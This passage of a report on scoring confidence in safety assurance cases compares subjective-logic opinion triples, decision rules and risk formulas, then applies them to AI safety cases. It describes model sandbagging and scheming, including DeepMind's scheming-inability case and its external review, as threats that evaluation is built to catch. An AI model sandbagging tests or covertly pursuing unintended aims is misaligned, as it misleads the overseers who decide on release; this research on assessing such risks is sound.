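Much of the problem comes from the OR. With multiplication, the failed test moves the top claim from mostly belief to mostly disbelief.

The problem with fusion remains, however. Graydon and Holloway point out that a wrong compiler setting could make the finished program unsafe even though the source code is correct. Testing could reveal this, but a proof or an inspection of the source code would miss it. If a test fails for this reason, more evidence about the source code shouldn't offset the failure, yet fusing in the inspection result increases belief in the software claim.

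The assessor can avoid this by splitting the software claim into two claims, that the source code is correct and that the compiled program behaves as the source code says. The proof and the inspection support the first, and the failed test counts mainly against the second. The assessor then combines the two by multiplication. Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to explain a failed test before calculating anything is also good advice for users of triples, because nobody knows which claim the test counts against until someone finds the cause.

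### Pushing one input to its extremes

Another check is to set an important input to almost zero, then to almost one, and see whether confidence in the top claim changes. Graydon and Holloway did this with a Bayesian-network technique by Zhao and colleagues, varying the confidence that the list of hazards is complete.

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Confidence in safety, Zhao and colleagues | Confidence in safety, Bloomfield and Rushby's formula |
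|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.460% | 76.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.404% | 0.09% |

Nobody who completely distrusted a hazard analysis would be 86% confident that the system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby treat completeness as a sideclaim and multiply confidence in it by the 90% confidence in the subclaims. Their lowest input is 0.01%, but the formula works the same way. In practice, they would reject the argument in the last row before calculating anything.

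This reply also works for triples, because conditional deduction can treat completeness as a premise. Suppose the opinion about safety is (0.9, 0, 0.1) if the list is complete and vacuous (0, 0, 1) if it isn't. An opinion of (0.85, 0.15, 0) about completeness then gives (0.765, 0, 0.235) for safety. If the opinion about completeness is instead (0.001, 0.999, 0), belief in safety falls to 0.0009, as it should. With a base rate of 0.5, though, the projected probability is still about 0.5, so an assessor running this test should check the whole triple.

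Duan and colleagues' x-ray argument can't pass the test, because the completeness of its list of causes is given only as context, with no input to represent it.

In two other counterexamples, the inputs omit important information. The SERENE project, a European effort to model safety with Bayesian networks, used separate variables to summarise how often failures occur and how severe they are. Graydon and Holloway invented two systems with the same set of frequencies and the same set of severities. The worst failure is extremely rare in one system and the most common in the other. The expected harm differs by a factor of at least 100,000, but the model gives both systems identical results.

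In Nair and colleagues' technique, assessors rate a hazard log by answering questions such as whether there is information on the competence of the staff. If the records show that two engineers are incompetent, the answer is still "absolutely", so their log could get a very high rating. An assessor can catch this kind of mistake by asking, for each input, what score the worst possible system would get.

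### Comparing the formulas with people

Counterexamples can show that a technique sometimes fails, but finding out how well it usually works requires data. Graydon and Holloway found only two empirical evaluations across the twelve techniques.

Cyra and Górski gave 31 master's students a two-hour lecture and divided them into three groups, each working on one type of argument. Every student received five simple arguments with ratings already assigned to the premises, and rated the conclusions. Some ratings were repeated by the same student, which allowed two comparisons:

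- The typical difference between a student's first and second rating of the same conclusion was 0.62 to 1.03 categories, depending on the type of argument and the scale.
- The typical difference between a student's rating and the formula's result was 0.66 to 1.10 categories.

(Both are root-mean-square differences, which give extra weight to large ones.)

The formula therefore agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with themselves, which is encouraging. But a difference of one category is large. When W = 2, for example, moving from "high" to "very high" confidence is like going from three observations to eight.

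Cyra and Górski also used the students' answers to set the formula's scaling functions, and they don't mention testing it on answers they had held back, so it might fit new people or new arguments less well. More fundamentally, the experiment compares the formula with student opinion. If people tend to misjudge these arguments, a formula that matches their answers will be wrong too.

Nair and colleagues surveyed 21 safety experts, whom they chose themselves or recruited through LinkedIn. After a presentation of the technique, 13 agreed or strongly agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence, and the other eight were neutral. Graydon and Holloway note that survey respondents sometimes give the answers they think the researchers want. The experts had no data on the technique's accuracy, so the survey measured their expectations.

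### What practitioners use

Diemert (2026) interviewed 19 people for *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*. All had worked on real assurance cases, and they averaged 16 years' experience in assurance. Thirteen knew of quantitative methods but had never used one on a real system, and two had used one. All 19 had used peer review, 12 had used defeaters and nine had used checklists.

Thirteen had a negative opinion of quantitative methods, and only one had a clearly positive one. The critics worried that the results might not be trustworthy, and one said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number." They also worried that reducing an argument to a few numbers would lose too much of it, and that a regulator might not accept the results.

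These interviews explain why engineers rarely use the methods, but they are poor evidence about the methods' accuracy, since almost none of the critics had tried one. Diemert also recruited the participants through professional contacts. Still, 16 of the 19 thought that assessing confidence in some form should be mandatory or at least recommended. The alternative they all relied on also has doubters, including one participant who felt that colleagues trusted peer review too much.

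Effort was the most common barrier, which 13 participants mentioned. Diemert notes that some methods need two to four inputs for each element of an argument, and that a real case may have around 500 elements. Someone would then have to choose 1,000 to 2,000 numbers, and someone else would have to check them.

### False precision

A confidence of 0.826374 looks more carefully measured than 0.8, even if both come from the same expert's rough judgement. Graydon and Holloway warn that this apparent precision could make an unproven quantitative technique more dangerous than an equally unproven qualitative one, because readers may trust the numbers more. They are responding to the argument that assessors need some method and might as well use the ones available.

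Readers can also mistake the computed confidence, which describes an assessor's belief in a claim, for a measure of how often the system fails. According to Diemert, accomplished engineers sometimes take a confidence of 0.96 to mean that the system will fail four times in 100, and Diemert first read it that way too.

Small changes are hard to interpret too. Diemert points out that if confidence rises from 0.87 to 0.89 after more work, there is no established way to tell whether the difference means anything. When Cyra and Górski's students rated the same conclusion twice, their two ratings often differed by most of a category, so a rise of 0.02 could easily be noise.

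To find out how many digits are justified, an assessor can vary the inputs within the range that the experts consider reasonable. Suppose a claim needs 20 independent subclaims, and an expert can't say whether each has a probability of 0.98 or 0.99. The top claim's probability is then anywhere from 0.67 to 0.82, so reporting it as 0.74 would be misleading. Averaging the subclaims' probabilities would give a narrower range, from 0.98 to 0.99, but only because an average is insensitive to the problems that the masking test reveals.

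Diemert and Weber designed Certus around words such as "high" partly to avoid false precision. Each word stands for a range of values with no sharp boundaries, so the result doesn't look like a measurement. But using words doesn't make the judgement more reliable. Cyra and Górski's students also used words, and their individual judgements were still inconsistent.

### Testing repeatability and prediction

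Graydon and Holloway propose three tests that would provide better evidence: whether different assessors get similar results when they apply a technique to the same argument, whether different but equally acceptable arguments about the same system give similar results, and whether systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents. In 2025, Diemert and Weber still listed the lack of case studies and controlled experiments among the probable reasons for the limited use of quantitative methods.

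A team can run the first test itself by having two people form their triples independently. They should compare the whole triples, because different triples can give the same projected probability. For example, with a base rate of 0.5, (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) and (0.80, 0, 0.20) both give 0.90. With W = 2, the first is equivalent to 18 observations, one of them unfavourable, and the second to eight favourable ones. The two people therefore disagree about how much evidence there is and whether any of it points to a problem that needs investigating.

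Agreement isn't enough, because a technique that always reports "medium confidence" would be perfectly repeatable. For the second test, the team could ask someone to write another argument for the same system from the same evidence. This is more work, but it would expose the kind of sensitivity to scope found in both multiplication and equally weighted averages.

The third test is the hardest, since accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential. Diemert argues that nobody can show a method's results to be "correct", because confidence is a judgement and informed people differ. Diemert instead asks whether users understand the method, whether its results change predictably when the inputs change, and whether they match users' intuition, among other criteria. A technique that fails these is probably not worth using. But five of the twelve techniques were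 meant to help people judge more accurately than they could unaided, and matching users' intuition can't show that a technique does this.

Diemert's objection is also too strong for claims that eventually turn out true or false. If an assessor gives many claims a projected probability of 0.95, about 95% of them should prove true, regardless of how anyone felt about each one. Collecting enough claims to check this is difficult. Twenty independent claims would all prove true 36% of the time if the correct probability is 0.95 and 12% of the time if it is 0.90, so a perfect record on 20 claims is only weak evidence for 0.95 over 0.90. There may never be enough top-level safety claims for this check, but there could be enough low-level ones, such as claims that a component will pass its next inspection. A team that records its opinions about these can start checking its calibration within months.

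## Reaching and reporting a decision

Someone eventually has to decide whether to approve the system, order a repair or ask for more evidence. An assessor with an opinion about the top claim can base that decision on the projected probability, on separate limits for disbelief and uncertainty, or on belief alone. These rules can lead to different decisions on the same evidence.

### Three decision rules

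The simplest rule is to approve the system if the projected probability P is above a threshold, which should reflect the costs of the two possible mistakes. If approving an unsafe machine would do harm L, and rejecting a safe one would lose benefit B, approval has the better expected result when

P > L / (L + B)

A regulator who considers a wrong approval nine times as bad as a wrong rejection should set the approval threshold at 0.9. If a wrong approval is 99 times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.99.

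This works well when approval and rejection are the only options and people accept the base rate. But engineers can usually also repair the system or test it further, and P doesn't show which would help. Setting separate limits on disbelief and uncertainty does show this, because high disbelief calls for a repair and high uncertainty calls for better evidence.

A worst-case rule treats belief, b, as the probability. This is the same as setting the base rate to zero, so none of the uncertainty counts in the claim's favour.

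The table applies the rules to four hypothetical opinions about the timer interlock. The thresholds for P and b are 0.9, and the limits are 0.05 for disbelief and 0.10 for uncertainty.

| Opinion (b, d, u) | P with a = 0.5 | Threshold on P | Limits on d and u | Threshold on b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.01, 0.04) | 0.97 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| (0.85, 0.01, 0.14) | 0.92 | Approve | Collect evidence | Reject |
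| (0.92, 0.08, 0) | 0.92 | Approve | Repair | Approve |
| (0.80, 0.08, 0.12) | 0.86 | Reject | Repair, then collect evidence | Reject |

The worst-case rule approves the third interlock, despite evidence of a fault, and rejects the second, which mainly needs more tests. It also can't distinguish an interlock that nobody has tested from one that is certain to fail, because b is zero for both. The belief b is also not always a true minimum. Unrepresentative tests can make it too high, and so can subjective logic's multiplication operator, which gave a belief of one third when one of two necessary subclaims had no evidence. The rule is most useful when the harm would be irreversible and nobody can defend a base rate.

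The limits are the best guide to what to do next. They are at least as strict as the threshold on P here, because any opinion that meets both limits has a P of at least 0.90 when a = 0.5. If an opinion breaks both limits, the repair should come first, since tests of the old design would provide little evidence about the new one. For the same reason, the assessor should move some of the old belief into uncertainty after the repair.

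Subjective logic doesn't supply the limits. Safety standards already set stricter requirements where the possible harm is greater, as in the five levels, A to E, of the DO-178C standard for aircraft software. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a numerical estimate of confidence can help engineers decide how far to relax the evidence requirements for lower-risk items. They also warn that small doubts can add up. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking program might be acceptable, but not a hundred.

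### Deciding again during operation

Approval should remain open to review if evidence keeps arriving. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* suggests that fleet operators could escalate when disbelief passes a threshold. They might adjust the system's settings, block it from certain situations or add human oversight. Engineers could use the same signals to decide when to collect data or retrain a model, and regulators could receive periodic summaries with a record of each decision.

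The paper proposes acting only when a drop in confidence lasts for a minimum time or number of observations, to avoid constant switching. This may not filter out brief problems, because disbelief falls slowly. In the earlier example with little prior evidence, three violations in ten frames raised disbelief from 0.10 to 0.36. Over the next three clean windows, it would fall to 0.27, 0.22 and 0.18. With a limit of 0.2, a rule that waits for two consecutive windows above the limit would still react to a single bad window, but ten frames later.

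It would be better to count the bad windows directly and wait only before taking disruptive steps. For example, a car can slow down at the first violation, while its operator withdraws the function only after several.

Old evidence can also lose its value even if no new evidence arrives. The paper suggests increasing uncertainty over time to reflect this, so an approval that requires uncertainty to stay below a limit will eventually expire unless somebody renews the evidence. Suppose the limit is 0.10 and an opinion of (0.90, 0.02, 0.08) loses 1% of its belief and disbelief each month. Without new evidence, uncertainty would pass the limit in the third month and the approval would lapse.

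### From confidence to risk

A probability that a claim is true doesn't show how much harm would follow if it were false. Bloomfield and Rushby's risk formula from earlier, which they take from a 2018 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, includes both:

R = P·R_ok + (1 − P)·R_not

Suppose the opinion about the top claim is (0.90, 0.02, 0.08), the risk if the argument is right (R_ok) is negligible, and the risk if it is wrong (R_not) is 0.01, meaning a 1% chance of a serious accident each year. The formula then simplifies to

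R = (d + (1 − a)·u) × R_not

With a base rate of 0.5, the risk is (0.02 + 0.04) × 0.01 = 0.0006 per year. A base rate of 0 gives 0.001, and a base rate of 1 gives 0.0002. If the regulator allows at most 0.0005, the system passes only with a base rate of at least 0.625. The assessor then has to justify a base rate that high or reduce the uncertainty.

Two thirds of the 0.0006 comes from uncertainty and one third from disbelief, but more tests won't necessarily remove two thirds of the risk. Good results would lower the estimate and bad results would raise it, and if the assessor updates consistently, these effects cancel out on average. Testing helps because people can repair or reject the system after a bad result.

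R_not may be much harder to estimate than P. If R_not could be ten times higher or lower than 0.01, the possible risk runs from 0.00002 to 0.01, a 500-fold range. The opinion accounts for only a factor of five, so more work on the safety argument would do little to narrow the range. The money might be better spent on a second, independent cut-out that limits the harm when the argument is wrong.

P and R_not also have to refer to the same event. If P is the probability that the claim is true, R_not is the risk when the claim is false. If P is the probability that the argument is sound, R_not is the risk when the argument is unsound, which should usually be lower because a system with a flawed safety argument may still be safe.

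### True, false or uncertain

Hafver and colleagues avoid these calculations by allowing only three values. An assessor marks a claim at the bottom of the argument as true or false only when the knowledge behind it is strong, and otherwise marks it as uncertain.

The evidence must meet all four criteria, which cover its consistency, interpretation, source and method. There must also be enough representative evidence, and someone must have searched for counter-evidence and hidden assumptions. If the source has a conflict of interest, another trusted party must verify the evidence. Qualified independent experts must approve any unconventional method.

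People can still use a claim that fails these criteria as an assumption in the argument if they can enforce it, detect when it stops being true and respond, or reasonably require somebody else to control it.

The values then pass from subclaims up to the claims they support. Each step needs a justification, and the claim takes the value of its subclaims only if that justification is true. Otherwise the claim is uncertain.

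In the crack-detection example, inferring the top claim from the test results relies on the justification that experts detect cracks equally well in photographs and close up. That justification is uncertain, so the top claim is uncertain too, however good the test results are. By contrast, Hafver and colleagues accept as an assumption that the photographs will cover at least the area planned for the physical inspection, because people can check and control this.

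After this verdict, the obvious next step is to have experts inspect some structures both ways and compare the results. Testing the tool on another thousand photographs would not help.

Hafver and colleagues admit that their rule has a probabilistic version. If A is the conclusion from the subclaims and B is the justification, it is

P(claim) = P(A)·P(B) + 0.5·(1 − P(B))

They warn against using it, because a probability may suggest more precision than the knowledge supports. With P(A) = 0.95 and P(B) = 0.6, for example, the formula gives 0.77. Subjective logic's deduction operator gives the same figure if the claim has a vacuous opinion whenever the justification fails, but it also gives a belief of 0.57, a disbelief of 0.03 and an uncertainty of 0.40, which comes from doubt about the justification. Reporting these three values partly answers the warning, but they still depend on somebody's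 choice of 0.6 for P(B).

Under the three-valued method, Hafver and colleagues would not accept any argument with remaining uncertainties, and a real case with hundreds of elements will probably have some. The method can't show whether such a case is nearly good enough or hopeless. They have not yet tried it on real cases. It may be most useful as a check before any arithmetic, much like Bloomfield and Rushby's requirement to deal with every defeater first.

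### An AI model that may lack a dangerous ability

AI developers sometimes argue that a model is safe to release because it lacks the ability to cause serious harm. Suppose a developer claims that a new model can't carry out a dangerous type of cyberattack. An expert reads the test results and gives the opinion (0.90, 0.04, 0.06), which means 0.90 belief, 0.04 disbelief and 0.06 uncertainty.

The tests may under-elicit the model, that is, fail to bring out everything it can do. The model might do better with other tools or instructions, or it might have deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). The assessor therefore sets trust in the tests at only 60% and applies trust discounting.

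| | b | d | u | P with a = 0.5 | P with a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's opinion | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| After discounting | 0.54 | 0.024 | 0.436 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

Someone who saw only 0.76 wouldn't know that more than two fifths of the weight is uncommitted, that 0.22 of the 0.76 comes from the base rate, or that other base rates could put the probability anywhere from 0.54 to 0.98. They might take the remaining 0.24 as evidence that the model is dangerous, when disbelief is only 0.024. An opinion of (0.76, 0.24, 0) has the same projected probability, but it would mean that the tests had found substantial signs of the ability.

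With the thresholds used for the interlock, none of the three rules supports release on this claim alone. The assessor can also see from the limits on disbelief and uncertainty that the evidence needs to improve. More tests of the same kind won't be enough, because even if they raised the expert's opinion to (1, 0, 0), discounting would reduce it to (0.6, 0, 0.4), with a P of 0.80 at a base rate of 0.5. To raise P to 0.9 with the expert's original opinion, trust in the tests would have to rise from 0.60 to 0.93. A separate team could help by trying to draw out the ability with better tools and extra training.

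The developer could also reduce the harm that would follow if the claim were false. Safeguards that cut R_not to a tenth would lower the risk as much as raising P from 0.76 to 0.98.

The choice of base rate matters here because under-elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. An assessor who distrusts the tests therefore has a reason to choose 0.2 over 0.5. If there is specific evidence of under-elicitation, such as a similar model whose scores jumped when it got better tools, the assessor should also add disbelief.

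The worst-case rule depends on whether the claim asserts safety or danger. For the opposite claim, that the model *has* the ability, the opinion is (0.024, 0.54, 0.436). Using belief alone would put the probability of danger at 0.024, the most optimistic reading. The cautious figure for a claim of danger is its plausibility, b + u, which is 0.46.

### Asking language models for probabilities

Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a way to get figures like the 60% in this example from a language model. They based it on the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise. They used 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, assigned them roles such as economist or policy analyst, and ran up to five rounds. They gave more weight in the final figure to copies whose answers stayed stable.

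They first tried the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The model's probabilities were better calibrated than those on Metaculus. This is encouraging, but calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If 40 of the 100 events happened, someone who answered 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated without knowing which events were more likely.

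Barrett and colleagues then asked for the probability that each of eight defeaters to a cybersecurity safety case was true. The table gives four of the results.

| Defeater | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined test scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a system down | 67% |
| Models scheme and get around fine-tuning | 19% |

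Across ten runs, the standard deviation for each defeater was between four and seven percentage points. The method is therefore fairly repeatable, but copies of one model have the same training and may make the same mistakes. An assessor who treated 50 copies as independent experts would greatly understate the uncertainty.

The estimates are also single probabilities. To draw intervals around the forecasts in the Metaculus test, Barrett and colleagues treated each one as if it rested on ten observations. With W = 2, that would give every forecast an uncertainty of 0.17, whether or not the model had any relevant information.

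Such figures can still show how much a decision depends on trust in the tests. If the hypothetical assessor took 68% as the chance that the tests were worthless, trust would fall from 0.60 to 0.32. The opinion would become (0.29, 0.01, 0.70), and P would be 0.64 with a base rate of 0.5 or 0.43 with a base rate of 0.2. Treating the 68% this way is probably too harsh, since tests that miss some abilities can still provide evidence about others.

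These researchers found that seven components would each need about 99.3% confidence to give 95% confidence overall. They concluded that credible confidence figures are very hard to obtain, but that trying to produce them can improve the safety case.

### How reviewers judged a real inability case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for the claim that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). The company argued that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) to cause such harm. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

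*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of the argument that took about four person-months. The reviewers judged that the stealth tests gave "moderate confirmation" that the model did not reliably show top human-level stealth on those particular tasks, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacked such stealth in actual use. They judged the situational-awareness tests similarly. In the hypothetical cyber claim, the discount from 0.90 to 0.54 represents the same gap between a test result and what a model can do after release.

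The reviewers chose words over point estimates. They said that any numbers would have been highly subjective and that the pieces of evidence overlapped. In addition, the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to deployment.

The reviewers' words, however, describe how strongly the results support a claim, not how much they believe it. "Weak confirmation" means that the results are only a little more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Such results change the reviewers' belief only slightly, so a reader can't turn the phrase into a triple without knowing how probable they thought the claim was beforehand.

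Some of their objections were unrelated to the tests. One example was the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty software update disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. This counts against the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, so better stealth tests would not answer the objection. If the argument used triples of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, the objection would lower belief in the inference but leave the opinion about the test results unchanged.

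Google DeepMind listed several defeaters itself but still expected its argument to hold in the near future. The reviewers noted that the company neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. They also couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research.

### What developers and governments ask for

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the safety frameworks of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases. They object that research on these cases concentrates on testing a finished model, while in established practice a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of careful decisions throughout its development, with testing as only one part of the evidence.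 An opinion formed just before release can therefore leave out useful evidence, such as how the developer chose the training data and methods.

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, took a more relaxed view of testing in 2024. It wrote that capability evaluations were enough for the models of the time, because those models lacked the abilities needed for harms such as irreversible loss of human control. It expected much more capable models to require other arguments, and said that nobody could yet write full safety cases for them. It did not set a numerical level of confidence in that account.

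*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of a fictional customer of an AI company, a robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its product code. A safety case for the underlying model would help the company, but frontier developers don't currently supply one. The robot maker would have to form its own opinion with much of the relevant evidence missing, so its uncertainty should be high.

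The same work distinguishes situations by whether a system exists and whether anyone can observe and test it. People can check an assessment of an existing, testable system against results, but for something unprecedented, such as artificial superintelligence, they can only examine the reasoning, as in peer review. In the unprecedented case, u will be close to 1 and the base rate will largely determine P, so a threshold on P has little meaning. Barrett and colleagues recommend designing decisions to increase understanding, for example through gradual deployment. A small, closely watched release can produce the evidence that would justify a larger one, provided a failure at that scale would be tolerable.

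None of these examples uses a triple. The 2025 study of confidence in AI safety cases used single probabilities, and the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case used words. Herd and colleagues, who include a researcher from the engineering company Bosch, do use triples, but they describe the practical adoption of quantitative confidence methods in general as "still weak".

### Presenting the opinion to the decision-maker

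Executives who decide whether to release an AI model may have little technical background. Barrett and colleagues (2025) advise showing them confidence visually where possible, instead of in text. Jøsang's triangle is one option, but a bar divided into belief, disbelief and uncertainty needs less explanation. For the cyber claim, the bar would be 54% belief, 2% disbelief and 44% uncertainty.

Herd and colleagues say that practitioners also need an intuitive way to translate opinions into qualitative levels. A single label such as "moderate confidence" would hide the same information as a single probability does. It would be better to label each part, for example "moderate support, little counter-evidence, high uncertainty", and print the numbers beside the words.

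A short report on the cyber claim might read:

> We do not recommend release based on this claim alone. The tests give moderate support for the claim that the model lacks the ability (belief 0.54) and little evidence against it (disbelief 0.02). Much remains unknown (uncertainty 0.44), mainly because the tests may not have revealed everything the model can do. The probability that the claim is true is 0.63 with a base rate of 0.2 and 0.76 with a base rate of 0.5. A separate team should repeat the tests with better tools before we decide again.

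The full record should also give the expert's original opinion, the reason for choosing 60% trust, the source of each base rate and the limits the company set before it saw the results. If the limits were not set in advance, a manager under pressure to release could raise the limit on uncertainty to 0.45.

The person who signs a report may not have understood it, even if it is clear. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that decision-makers show their understanding by reasoning about the case, explaining it, predicting what would happen if something changed, challenging it and revising it. They have designed tests for this but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

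For the cyber claim, one such question could be how the opinion should change if the separate team also finds low scores. The correct answer is that trust in the tests should rise, which moves weight from uncertainty mostly into belief. A manager who expects disbelief to fall a lot has probably mistaken the missing 0.24 for evidence that the model is dangerous.
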